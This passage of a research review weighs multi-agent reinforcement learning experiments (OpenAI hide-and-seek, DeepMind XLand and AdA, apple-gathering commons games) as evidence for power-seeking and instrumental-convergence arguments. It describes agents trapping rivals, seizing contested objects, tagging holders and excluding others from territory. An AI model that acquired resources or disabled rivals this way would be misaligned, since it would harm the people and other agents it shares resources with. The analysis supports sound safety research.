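A penalty that reduced the reward for trapping delayed it and changed the technique, but did not prevent it. This is weak evidence about how easily developers could train such behaviour away, a question Carlsmith left open. It is weak because the designers weren't trying to stop the trapping, and a penalty aimed directly at pushing seekers might have worked at once.

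In this report's terms, this is denial with an unusual target, because the hiders protected the food by controlling the seekers rather than the food itself. People who worry about power-seeking will find this the most uncomfortable result in the paper, since the agents learned to treat their opponents like any other movable object. But the seekers were easy to trap because of a peculiar rule that kept them still for half the episode while the hiders could push them around. Someone who reasoned only from the goal of protecting the food would have expected the hiders to hold it, and the designers also predicted the wrong behaviour.

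### Agents rewarded for novelty

All the agents described so far had rivals. Baker's team also trained agents in the same physical world with a reward for curiosity, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. In its simplest form, a program counts how often an agent has met each state of the world and pays it

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

for a state it has now met $N$ times. A new state therefore earns 0.1, and by the hundredth visit the same state earns only 0.01. Agents and objects started in one quarter of the arena, which left plenty to explore.

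The result depended on how the state was defined. When the state included only each box's position on the floor, a single agent moved boxes a lot and learned to navigate. When it also included the boxes' rotation and velocity, the agent moved them much less. The same was true for groups of one to three agents when the state included everything they observed. Presumably, an agent can reach unfamiliar states without going near a box when so many details can vary. Random network distillation, a more elaborate method, rewards an agent for reaching states in which one network fails to predict the output of another. It did slightly better than counting when the state included everything the agents observed.

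OpenAI compared the two kinds of training to argue that competition is the better source of skills that people recognise. Hide-and-seek agents built shelters, while the curious agents moved objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion". The comparison also bears on the breadth claim. The curious agents had a different goal in the same world, and they handled the boxes a lot but did nothing that looked like securing them. This is expected given their incentives, because a locked box can't supply new positions. But this is only one goal, and the team measured how far agents and boxes moved, not whether agents held on to anything. Still, the comparison shows that access to lockable objects isn't enough to make agents trained by reinforcement learning build shelters.

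### Trained agents in new situations

To find out what agents retain from the old rules, researchers have to put a trained policy in a new situation, since retraining shows what agents learn under the new ones. The simplest test is zero-shot, meaning the policy gets no further training. Baker's team tested trained agents with up to six hiders instead of at most three, three or four ramps instead of two, and more boxes than before. The hiders' reward fell only gradually in each case. Each unlocked ramp gives seekers another way into the fort, so the gradual decline suggests that hiders secured at least some of the extra ramps and could handle more than the two they had trained with. But the extra ramps were real threats, so the test doesn't show whether hiders would keep locking ramps that posed no threat.

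The team's five transfer tests moved the agents further from the original game. Each is a task for a single agent with the familiar kinds of objects and actions:

- **Object Counting.** The agent watches six boxes slide left or right behind walls and must report how many went each way.
- **Lock and Return.** It must find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to where it started.
- **Sequential Lock.** It must lock four boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms.
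- **Construction From Blueprint.** It must place boxes on one to four marked sites.
- **Shelter Construction.** It must enclose a cylinder with boxes.

In the counting task, the team froze the policy and trained only a small add-on to read the answer from the network's memory. In the other four tasks, they continued training the agents on the new task's reward. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents pretrained with count-based curiosity and with networks trained from scratch.

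Pretraining on hide-and-seek gave agents a modest advantage in the Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and Construction From Blueprint tasks. In Object Counting, they did slightly worse than curiosity-driven agents. In Shelter Construction, they reached the same final reward as agents trained from scratch, but took slightly longer.

That last result is odd, because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes enclosing themselves with boxes. OpenAI wrote that the agents clearly had the skill to move objects precisely and build a shelter, but could not use it "in other contexts" with only a little further training. The researchers suspected that the networks had learned entangled representations, in which the part that places a box is hard to separate from the parts that deal with seekers and preparation time.

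Baker's team also ran the tests with policies saved at each of the six stages. Performance on Lock and Return improved steadily across the stages, and the last policy did 20% better than the first. The stage made little difference in the two building tasks. A policy from the running-and-chasing stage, before agents had learned to use any tools, did about as well as policies that had mastered forts and ramps. It seems that the agents' improved memory for places carried over to the tests but their skill with objects did not.

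If training had left the agents with a general habit of acquiring things, such as gathering boxes and locking them around whatever mattered, that habit would probably have helped in Shelter Construction. The agents had no head start there, which counts somewhat against the persistence claim, though the evidence is thin.

The tests measured task success, not unnecessary acquisition. In every task, the team reset the network's final layer to random values before the new training, which cut the direct link between what the network had learned to detect and what it did. Training on a new reward would also tend to overwrite old habits. A proper test of whether those habits persist would put an unmodified hider in an arena without seekers, penalize each lock, and count the locks.

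### Attempts to reproduce the stages elsewhere

Mei and colleagues' replication of the first four stages is still the closest to the original. Other groups have made more changes and have usually reproduced less of the original result.

In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) let the agents fly. They left out ramps, which are useless to agents that can fly over walls, and added windows and doorways that hiders could block with movable props. Seekers learned to chase the hiders, who learned to seal themselves in. But the hiders received a reward for closing each opening and trained on four levels of increasing difficulty, so their forts were not emergent in the sense that OpenAI's were.

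Without the graded levels, the hiders in this study only ran away, but they may have had too little training to discover anything else. The comparison covered 3.3 million steps, or roughly 1,100 episodes at the full length of 3,072 steps, whereas OpenAI's hiders needed about 25 million episodes to start building. Kamal and colleagues also report that their hiders learned to shelter in 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's, but the OpenAI figure counts episodes, not steps. At 240 steps per episode, it equals about 6 billion steps.

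Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game on Madrona, an engine that runs thousands of simulated worlds at once on a graphics processor. It runs at 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as fast as OpenAI's published simulator on an ordinary 32-thread processor. From early training runs and OpenAI's step counts, they estimated that fort building and ramp use would emerge in under four hours on one graphics card, and the full sequence in about a day and a half. These estimates assume that agents would learn at the same rate as OpenAI's. The paper doesn't report that any stage appeared.

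| Work | Main changes | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | New training software | First four |
| *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* | One room, one box, one ramp; chosen starting situations | First four |
| *AutoDIME* | Wider quadrant arena | First four, sometimes only with a teacher |
| Kamal and colleagues | Flying agents, no ramps, reward for closing openings | Chasing and fort building |
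| *AgentGarten* | Pretrained agents, one per side | Shelters and ramp use |
| Shacklett and colleagues | Faster simulator | None reported |

*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) doesn't belong in this list despite its name. Its hider learns to avoid a scripted seeker among obstacles. The hider can only move, turn or stand still, so it cannot grab objects.

None of these projects reports box surfing or the defence against it. OpenAI's agents took about 380 million episodes to learn surfing, which depends on a quirk of how they move that a rebuilt simulator might not reproduce. Evidence for ramp defence now comes from several versions of the game and more than one set of training software, but only OpenAI's runs provide evidence that hiders will lock everything in sight.

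### Discovery and the form of control

The variants support the discovery claim fairly well. Without any reward for touching objects, hiders denied seekers the ramp when they could not lock it, fenced in food when the fence was short enough, and trapped their rivals whether or not going near the wall reduced their reward. The failures limit the claim, however. Hiding part of the arena from the value network was enough to stop ramp defence from appearing, as was using a small batch in the main game.

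How the hiders took control depended closely on the rules. In different variants, they carried a box, locked a ramp, dragged a ramp indoors, pushed a ramp out of the world or imprisoned the other team. An observer who knew only that the agents would "seek resources" could not have predicted which tactic they would use.

All of the object-securing variants, however, kept teams with opposed interests and a period when only the hiders could act. Baker's team describes no version in which hiders and seekers could open any lock, or in which both sides started moving at once. Those changes would have reduced the advantage of seizing objects early and shown whether agents secure objects less when that advantage shrinks.

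## XLand: agents trained across a vast range of games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built XLand, an environment where all players start moving at once, nobody can fix an object in place for more than a few seconds at a time, and the goals change from one task to the next. Hide-and-seek, by contrast, gave the hiders a head start and locks that their rivals could not open. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents across XLand's range of goals and then tested them on games they had never played.

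### A world, some goals and other players

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players, or co-players. A program generates the world by laying out flat tiles and ramps at several heights, scattering movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow, and placing up to three players. An agent sees a small first-person colour image and can walk, look around, grab an object and use a gadget.

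Each player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for 5 seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player from the world for 3 seconds, then returns it to its starting position. An episode lasts two minutes (900 steps). A lock in hide-and-seek could last the whole round, but an XLand agent can keep an object only by holding it, guarding it or using the gadget repeatedly.

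Goals are logical combinations of simple statements about the current state of the world. Each of the 212 available statements relates two things: one is near the other (within a metre), on it, sees it or holds it. A set of statements that must all be true together is an option, and a goal offers one or more options, any of which is enough. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

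$$r(s)=\max_i\ \min_j\ \phi_{ij}(s).$$

An option's minimum is 1 only if all its statements are true, and the maximum across options is 1 if at least one option meets that condition. The agent therefore earns one point for each step in which its goal is satisfied, up to 900 per episode.

Take a goal that Stooke and colleagues use as an illustration. One option is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere. The other is to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. An invented episode might go like this:

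| Steps | What happens | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | The agent searches for the spheres | 0 | 0 |
| 201–500 | It stands by the yellow sphere with the empty-handed opponent in view | 1 | 300 |
| 501–600 | The opponent grabs the yellow sphere and runs off | 0 | 300 |
| 601–900 | The agent, now holding the purple sphere, stays close to the yellow one | 1 | 600 |

Holding the purple sphere is part of what this goal rewards, whereas holding the yellow one would have been instrumental, helping the agent score without being rewarded itself. If the agent had picked up the yellow sphere at step 201 and kept the opponent from taking it, it could have scored in all of the last 700 steps and gained another 100 points. A recording of an agent carrying a sphere doesn't show whether the holding is rewarded or instrumental.

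Many XLand goals reward possession itself. Of the 212 statements, 18 are about holding, and half of those are about what the opponent holds. The program that generates a game starts by drawing three statements, so if each is equally likely to be drawn, up to 23% of games include one about holding. The program can also negate a statement, so a goal may require that the opponent is *not* holding the yellow sphere, which rewards the agent for keeping it from the opponent.

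Slabs are the only objects that no goal mentions, so an agent that deliberately uses one must be using it as a means to something else.

### How training chose the games

Many randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for a given agent to learn from. Before training on a proposed task, the system therefore has the agent play it ten times and a control policy, which acts at random, play it ten times as well. The task must pass three filters:

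1. The agent seldom scores high. For example, the system might reject any task in which the agent earned more than 450 points even once.
2. The agent reliably beats the control policy, say by at least 2 points in all ten episodes.
3. The control policy does badly, with an average below 5 points, for instance.

Because of the filters, the training tasks are not a neutral sample of possible goals, which matters for the breadth claim. A goal such as "do not hold the yellow sphere" fails the third filter because a player acting at random will satisfy it most of the time. The system discards goals of this kind, which give an agent little reason to take control of anything.

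The filter thresholds also change. DeepMind trained a population of agents together, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared their scores on a separate set of tasks. Because some tasks offer far more reward than others, the team divided each score by the best that its known agents could achieve on that task. It then compared the agents' 10th, 20th and 50th percentile scores, which cover weak results as well as typical ones. When one agent was at least as good as another on all three and clearly better overall, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly changed some of the copy's settings.

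The team repeated this process for five generations. From the second generation onwards, each agent also learned during its first 4 billion steps to imitate the best agent of the previous generation, a technique known as distillation. That best agent also joined the pool of co-players, so later agents met better opponents.

In the first two generations, an agent earned a point for achieving its goal, then another for undoing it, and so on without a reset. This unusual reward was meant to make agents try things, because under the ordinary reward an agent that disturbs the world risks losing points it is already collecting. Unlike the reward for OpenAI's hiders, it also pushed agents towards handling objects, although it rewarded them for letting go of a sphere as well as for picking it up.

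Training depended heavily on such help. In an early-generation experiment, agents with neither the filters nor the alternating reward failed to learn any meaningful policy. In a later one, removing the filters alone cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. This limits the discovery claim, because reward for the goal alone was not enough to start learning in a space this large.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds across 200 billion steps. The best of them earned at least some reward in 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible even for a person. A physics bug had spoiled one, and the others required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

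From the third generation on, the training games shifted toward stronger co-players, goals with fewer options, and more competition. Stooke and colleagues define a game's competitiveness as the share of the combinations of true and false statements rewarding at least one player that leave another player without reward. Hide-and-seek scores 1, and a game in which the players have identical goals scores 0. Nobody programmed the shift. The filters discard games that an agent has mastered, and competitive games against strong players probably stay difficult the longest.

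An agent cannot see its co-player's goal, so it has to rely on what was usually true in training. If most of its recent games were competitive, it is reasonable for the agent to treat the other player as a rival. Any readiness to interfere with other players may therefore come from this mixture of games, and a less competitive mixture might have produced less of it.

### Taking, holding and tagging

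Stooke and colleagues list several behaviours that the agents showed across many games. In one, the agent tags a player holding an object relevant to the agent's goal, whatever that player is trying to do. The tagged player disappears for 3 seconds and returns at its starting point, which gives the agent time to reach the object. This is the nearest thing in XLand to a general habit of resource control, since it recurs across goals and the agent does it without knowing whether the holder is in the way. The holder might have been about to carry the object where the agent needed it, in which case tagging would reduce the agent's reward. The team gives no figures for how often agents tagged holders who were in the way or holders who were about to help.

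In one game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, a player scores by holding a sphere, unless the co-player holds the same sphere or the colour that beats it. Purple beats yellow, yellow beats black and black beats purple. In one test the co-player always went for the yellow sphere. The best agent of the fourth generation tended to pick up a sphere at random and scored nothing when it was the black one. The final agent took the yellow sphere from the co-player and kept it while the co-player tried to get it back.

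It did not need to, because it could have scored just as well by picking up the purple sphere, without a struggle. In the notation used earlier, $\Delta$ for control of the yellow sphere was close to zero, because an agent barred from touching it could have done about as well. A simpler explanation than a preference for seizing contested objects is that the agent had not worked out which colour beats which, and neither agent went looking for the purple sphere.

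In King of the Hill, a player scores while it is the only one on the top floor. Agents from both generations stayed there and pushed away anyone who came near. The goal directly rewards this territorial behaviour. Another task rewards the agent when a sphere on a slope is neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, scoring only while it fell. The final agent often pinned it against a wall with its body and scored for the rest of the episode. This goal also specified the outcome, but the agent found its own way to achieve it.

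In the best-known case, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, in a world with no ramp leading up. It had never faced this in training, because the world generator always kept such places accessible. The agent walked around the raised block and threw objects about. After about 5 seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it there, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

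| Behaviour | Did the goal reward possession or control itself? |
|---|---|
| Holding the hilltop | Yes |
| Pinning the rolling sphere | Yes, although it ruled out holding |
| Taking the yellow sphere | Yes, although another sphere would have done |
| Tagging a player that holds a relevant object | In some games |
| Freezing a slab as a ramp | No |

The slab is the clearest example of instrumental use. It was useful for only a few seconds, and the agent did not store it or keep it from anyone.

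DeepMind also tested the agents on hide-and-seek, which they had not trained on. The final agent, playing the hider, moved away from the seeker and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go round. Stooke and colleagues describe no forts in this test. DeepMind does mention agents using objects to block a view, but the game has no lasting locks, so a barricade would protect a hider much less than it did in OpenAI's game. Because the XLand agents also had no training in hide-and-seek, the comparison is only suggestive.

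### Avoiding fights and sharing a view

The team saved a copy of the final generation's agent every 10 billion steps to see how agents' interactions changed. It played each of the 13 copies against every copy, including itself, for a total of $13^2=169$ pairings. The copies had never trained against one another. In hide-and-seek and a game called Chicken, each pairing played one episode in each of 1,000 worlds. In a third game, about avoiding conflict, each pairing played 1,000 episodes in a single world.

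In the conflict game, one player scores if either the purple or the yellow sphere is on the orange floor, and the other scores only if the yellow sphere is on the grey floor. The first player starts equally far from both spheres, so the only obvious reason to choose the purple one is that the other player doesn't need it. Copies from later in training chose it more often. Their scores against themselves stayed about the same, so avoiding the conflict more often did not clearly benefit them in this game. Early copies kept competing for the yellow sphere and scored less and less as their opponents improved.

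If training had instilled a general urge to take what others want, the trend should have gone the other way. The agents had not learned restraint from this game, so they probably learned it in others, where fighting a capable opponent wastes time. That fits Bostrom's caveat that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile when it is difficult. But with only one world, a growing preference for purple spheres would produce the same curve as a growing reluctance to fight. Swapping the colours, or giving the agent a co-player that never moves, would have separated the two explanations, but the paper describes neither check.

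Chicken is a standard puzzle in game theory, in which each side would like to dominate but both lose if both try. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* gives these payoffs for a player in the XLand version:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Dominate | 2 | 0 |

Each number is how many options a player has. A player with two options has two ways to earn a point, but still earns at most one per step. Cooperating is also safer here than in the usual version, where a player who gives way to a dominating opponent does worse than one who meets another cooperator.

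The agents cooperated more as training went on when they played against copies of themselves, but dominated more when they played against copies from early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a weak partner because it requires two capable players.

The agents' apparent tendency to share with equals and dominate the weak may depend more on where weak players look than on what strong players do to them. To cooperate, a player needs the *other* player to see a yellow pyramid. To dominate, it must see the pyramid while the other does not. Each option also requires a clear line between certain objects, but neither requires an object to pass from one player to the other. A barely trained opponent may well wander off and never look at the pyramid, so a stronger player that finds it meets the main condition for dominating without doing anything to its opponent.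 This makes the result a doubtful reason for alarm about AI systems that face no serious rival.

### New goals halfway, failures and further training

During training, an agent's goal never changed within an episode. The team tested what would happen if it did, using 500 tasks with single-statement goals and co-players that stood still. Each episode ran for 1,350 steps. The goal changed after the first 450, and the team scored only the last 900. Agents that kept their memory scored almost exactly the same as agents whose memory the team wiped when the goal changed.

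This is modest evidence against the persistence claim, at least over a minute or so. If agents had held on to whatever served the old goal, they should have lost points on the new one. The network's design partly explains the result. The part that carries memory from step to step never receives the goal, which enters at a later stage, so little of the old goal remains after it is replaced. The test would also miss persistence that doesn't affect the score, such as an agent still carrying a sphere it no longer needs while walking to the right floor.

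The team wrote another 42 tasks by hand, and the final agent never scored in six of them. In three of the six, it had to get another player to move. In two of these it had to lead a co-player, which would follow it, to a certain floor, and in the third it had to herd a co-player towards some objects. OpenAI's hiders had learned to push their opponents into a corner, but they did so while those opponents could not move. Leading a player that can move requires some idea of how it will respond, and the XLand agent did not experiment to find out.

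In another failed task, the agent needed to bridge a wide gap in the floor, but it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a pit without an exit, so the agent had never needed to secure a way out in advance. It also failed tasks that required several ramps. Its success with the slab needs a qualification, because one of the six failed tasks has much the same description, using objects to reach a target on a higher floor.

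Further training on a single task helped a great deal. The team took a selection of the handwritten tasks and gave the agent 100 million more steps on each, about half an hour of computing. Since 900 points is the most anyone could score, the average results are easy to compare:

| Agent | Share of the 900-point bound |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Final agent with no further training | 39% |
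| Final agent after 100 million more steps | 77% |

Stooke and colleagues call this bound very loose, because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects. All three percentages therefore understate, by an unknown amount, how close the agents came to the best possible scores. In most of the tasks, the agent that started from scratch never scored. The experienced agent learned to lead the follower in the easier of the two versions.

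For the discovery claim, this suggests that how hard it is to find a way to take control depends a lot on what an agent already knows. An agent that could already find its way around and recognise success needed only a reward for getting a co-player onto a floor to learn how to do it. If an agent that starts from random behaviour fails, that is therefore weak evidence of what an experienced agent would find under the same rules.

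### What a few recorded episodes can establish

Much of the evidence for the more striking behaviour of XLand's agents comes from episodes that the researchers selected and described. These episodes are good evidence that an agent can behave in a certain way, but they don't show how often it does so or why.

Stooke and colleagues offer two interpretations of why the agent throws objects around beneath the upper floor. It may be looking for a hidden ramp, or it may have a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it has no better plan. The researchers acknowledge that intention is hard to determine and that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they recur consistently. They also show agents reaching the same pyramid in several ways, which makes a single lucky accident unlikely. But a policy that throws objects until something useful happens, and then exploits it,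 would also succeed repeatedly.

The agent's network continually predicts how much reward is to come, and this prediction rose sharply during the slab episode. Stooke and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the agent understood it had found a solution. In their account, though, the agent freezes the slab first, and the prediction jumps a moment later, when the pyramid comes into view beyond it. If the agent had frozen the slab *in order to* make a ramp, one might expect the prediction to rise before it used the gadget, or as it did so. The order of events fits the idea that the agent recognized the solution afterward at least as well as the idea that it planned it, although a network can contain information that its reward prediction doesn't reflect.

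In another episode, the agent stopped moving objects once it had reached its goal. It had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both of the others, while the black and yellow ones were apart. It shuffled them for most of a minute, came upon the right arrangement, looked it over and left the cubes alone. An agent with a compulsion to handle objects would have kept moving them, but doing so would have lost it points, so the episode shows only that its handling of objects responded to reward.

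Counting how often the agent freezes slabs would be more informative than any number of recordings. For instance, researchers could place slabs in worlds with and without a ramp and compare the counts. If the agent froze them equally often in both, it would have a habit of freezing slabs. If it froze them mainly where they gave access to the target, that would be much better evidence of tool use, whatever one thinks about intention.

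### A successor without rivals

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extended XLand and trained an agent called AdA. Tasks in the new version can include rules that turn some objects into others. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see the rules, so it has to experiment to find out what leads to reward. It plays the same task several times in a row and keeps its memory between attempts. On 30 handwritten tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players.

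These tasks gave agents a reason not to grab every object. A world could contain up to ten distractor objects, which had no part in the solution. It could also have dead-end rules, which used up necessary objects and could make the task unsolvable. The team included the dead ends partly to discourage agents from triggering every rule they could.

Bauer and colleagues describe experimentation and division of labour in their main results, but no taking or hoarding of objects. This is unsurprising, because all the multiplayer training games gave both players the same goal, so neither could gain by keeping an object from the other. AdA also failed a task in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever arose in training despite the wide range of tasks.

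### Counting across goals

To test the breadth claim, researchers could draw games and goals at random and find how often control of some object would raise an agent's reward by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The quantity they want is

$$B(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[\Delta(G,R)>\varepsilon\big].$$

XLand could provide a useful estimate, unlike hide-and-seek, which has only two goals however many episodes the agents play. XLand's test set combines 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-players each, for 11,746 tasks, and the goals range from cooperative to fully opposed. Every test world contains 12 objects, including three slabs that no goal can mention. Researchers could sample these tasks, train one agent that may move the objects its goal doesn't mention and another that may not, and compare their scores.

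Stooke and colleagues reported how scores varied with the type of goal, but not how often controlling an object the goal did not mention raised those scores. They also did not report a simpler measure, how often agents held objects that their goals gave them no direct reason to hold.

The researchers had some of the data needed to estimate surplus acquisition. They collected 180,000 moments from test episodes, labelled each by whether the agent was holding something, and found that the network's activity reflected this. Splitting the same moments by whether the goal mentioned the held object would have given a first estimate. It would have needed careful interpretation, since an agent may pick up an unmentioned cube to clear a path, but even a rough figure would be better evidence of breadth than the story of the slab.

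Stooke and colleagues report that the XLand agent tends to seek out the other player to see what that player is doing, whatever the agent's own goal. Instrumental convergence would predict something like this, since information is useful for many goals. The observation is qualitative, like the one about tagging, and seeking information is very different from taking resources.

Even a full count would depend on XLand's goals, which are all about where objects and players are or who can see or hold them. Movable objects are therefore bound to matter more than they would for goals like proving theorems. The estimate would also depend on how the program weights different goals, a problem that comes up again in the formal results on breadth.

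The training also gave agents almost no reason to stockpile. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to gather resources partly because resources stay useful for purposes that come up later. An XLand agent knew its only goal from the first step and lost everything when the episode reset. Its discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away kept 37% of its weight and a reward half an episode away kept about 1%. In hide-and-seek, a reward 100 steps away kept 82%. If XLand agents rarely hoarded, that would be weak evidence about agents with longer horizons and goals they can't foresee.

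## Scarce food: exclusion, territory, trade and theft

In XLand, the goal varied and every test world had the same number of objects. In four other experiments, agents always earn reward from food, while the researchers change how much food there is, how easily an agent can keep others away from it, or what an agent can do with a surplus. The gain from control, $\Delta$, therefore changes while the goal stays much the same, so we can check whether the agents' behaviour changes with $\Delta$.

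### Two players and an apple patch

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for $N_{\text{tagged}}$ steps. A hit doesn't directly change either player's reward, so an agent gains from firing only by having all the apples to itself while its rival is gone.

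Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. After 40 million steps of training, the team counted how often agents fired while both players were in the game. Agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less if apples were plentiful and removal was brief. Leibo and colleagues call the length of the removal the "conflict cost", which is confusing because a longer removal harms the player that is hit but benefits the player that fires.

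A rough model shows why both numbers matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most $c$ apples per step, the patch grows $s$ apples per step, and hitting the rival takes $a$ steps of chasing and aiming. Two players who share the patch evenly get $\min(c, s/2)$ each, and a player alone gets $\min(c, s)$. Removing the rival once therefore gains about

$$N_{\text{tagged}}\,\big[\min(c,s)-\min(c,s/2)\big]-a\,\min(c,s/2)$$

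apples. With invented values of $c=0.1$ and $a=10$, the gains are:

| Apples grown per step | Rival out for 5 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +2.00 |
| 0.15 | −0.63 | −0.13 | +0.50 |
| 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the bottom row, the patch already feeds both players as fast as they can collect, so removing one does not let the other collect more. The model does not include rivals that fire back, but it fits the team's finding that when apples were very abundant, even the agents that gave the most weight to later reward did not learn to attack.

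Some of the extra beam use in environments with few apples may be idle firing rather than attacks. Agents there spend much of their time waiting, and they lose nothing by firing while they wait. Counting successful hits would have distinguished attacks from idle firing.

In Gathering, an agent clears rivals from the patch so that it can eat the apples. It would lose all its reward if the apples vanished, whereas a hider with a locked ramp would lose nothing if the ramp vanished. Exclusion in Gathering is therefore closer to securing a resource for use than to only denying it to others.

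### Longer horizons and larger networks

The team also changed the agents themselves. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives future reward more weight, attacked more readily. Leibo and colleagues point out that an attack takes time now and brings apples only later, so an agent that mostly counts immediate reward has little reason to attack. Agents that learned from a larger store of past play attacked less, probably because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim.

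Larger networks made agents more aggressive. Hitting a moving rival requires an agent to track it, while collecting apples hardly depends on the other player, so agents with small networks may be peaceful simply because they can't aim well.

In the team's second game, Wolfpack, wolves with larger networks hunted together more, which suggests that more capable learners aren't always more hostile. Two wolves chase a prey animal. When either one touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which takes coordination. The extra capacity seems to have helped agents learn whichever worthwhile strategy was harder to carry out, whether that was fighting or cooperating. The comparison covered only two network sizes, so it doesn't establish a general trend.

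The wolves also hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when they could share the reward from further away. Some looked for each other first and then for the prey, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. A longer horizon made agents less cooperative in this game too, but Leibo and colleagues explain this result only for Gathering.

### A shared stock that can run out

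In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the players take. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) instead describes a commons game in which the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within a radius of two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that chance |
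|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No regrowth before the reset |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 10 steps |

Picking apples from a cluster slows its regrowth, and picking the last one stops regrowth there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. A lone agent on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the stock to recover. In a group, an agent has much less reason to hold back, because the others can eat whatever it leaves.

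Agents in this game can also fire a beam. One hit removes an agent from play for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty for anyone. On a large open map, the group went through three phases.

For about 900 episodes, agents learned to move towards denser clusters of apples. Food was plentiful and firing at rivals brought no benefit, so they quickly learned not to fire. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random. The total recovered from about episode 1,500, as agents learned that when apples were very scarce, they could fire at a rival to remove it and eat what it would have eaten. As they fired more, the stock lasted longer, and the group's harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

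The harvest recovered because the beam reduced the number of agents eating at any one time. No agent was acting to conserve the stock for the group. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

Agents' use of the beam changed during training, as their use of the ramps did in hide-and-seek, but the beam is the more informative case. Hiders at first left the ramps alone and later learned to lock them. Agents in the commons game had the beam from the first episode, learned to stop using it, and took it up again when scarcity made it useful. A built-in taste for attacking rivals does not easily explain both changes.

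Agents first learned to fire when apples were very scarce, then kept firing as apples became more and more abundant. This may have been useful, since fewer harvesters left a healthier stock for later. It could also be a habit that had spread beyond the situations where it helped. Testing the trained agents on a map where apples never ran out would have shown which explanation was right, but the paper describes no such test.

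The agents also fired more than was good for the group. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, however many of the others used theirs. Every agent therefore had a reason to fire, but the average return was highest when seven of them did not.

### Territory

The team allowed only one of the twelve agents to fire, to see whether an agent with that advantage would claim part of the map. That agent learned to keep the others out of one area. It stayed within a smaller part of the map than they did and collected more apples. The other eleven generally exhausted the apples on the rest of the map, while the armed agent kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory.

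The armed agent controlled its patch of apples by leaving some unpicked. An agent with a simple urge to acquire would have stripped the patch, but this one could expect to eat the apples that grew later because its rivals couldn't get in.

In the next experiment, every agent could fire and the team changed the walls instead. Three of the maps had identical apples. In the first, each region had a single entrance. In the second, each region had two more entrances, and the third had no interior walls. Perolat and colleagues measured equality as

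$$E = 1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward and $N$ is the number of agents. If all twelve collect the same amount, $E$ is 1. If one agent takes everything, $E$ falls to $1/12$, or about 0.08.

Rewards were less equal on the map with single entrances, where one agent can guard a whole region from its doorway. The agent that first learned to do this did far better than the others until they caught up. On a fourth map, with single entrances and denser apples in one region, the early leader stayed ahead. Being first brought no such advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls. Omohundro's argument that the first to reach a resource can keep it therefore held only where the resource was easy to defend, and the advantage lasted only where one site was better than the rest.

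*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) studies how domestication might emerge in a small population of agents that each learn to maximise their own reward. The agents can produce food as well as find it. They can pick, drop, harvest and protect plants, and one kind of food grows without help.

### Barter between farmers

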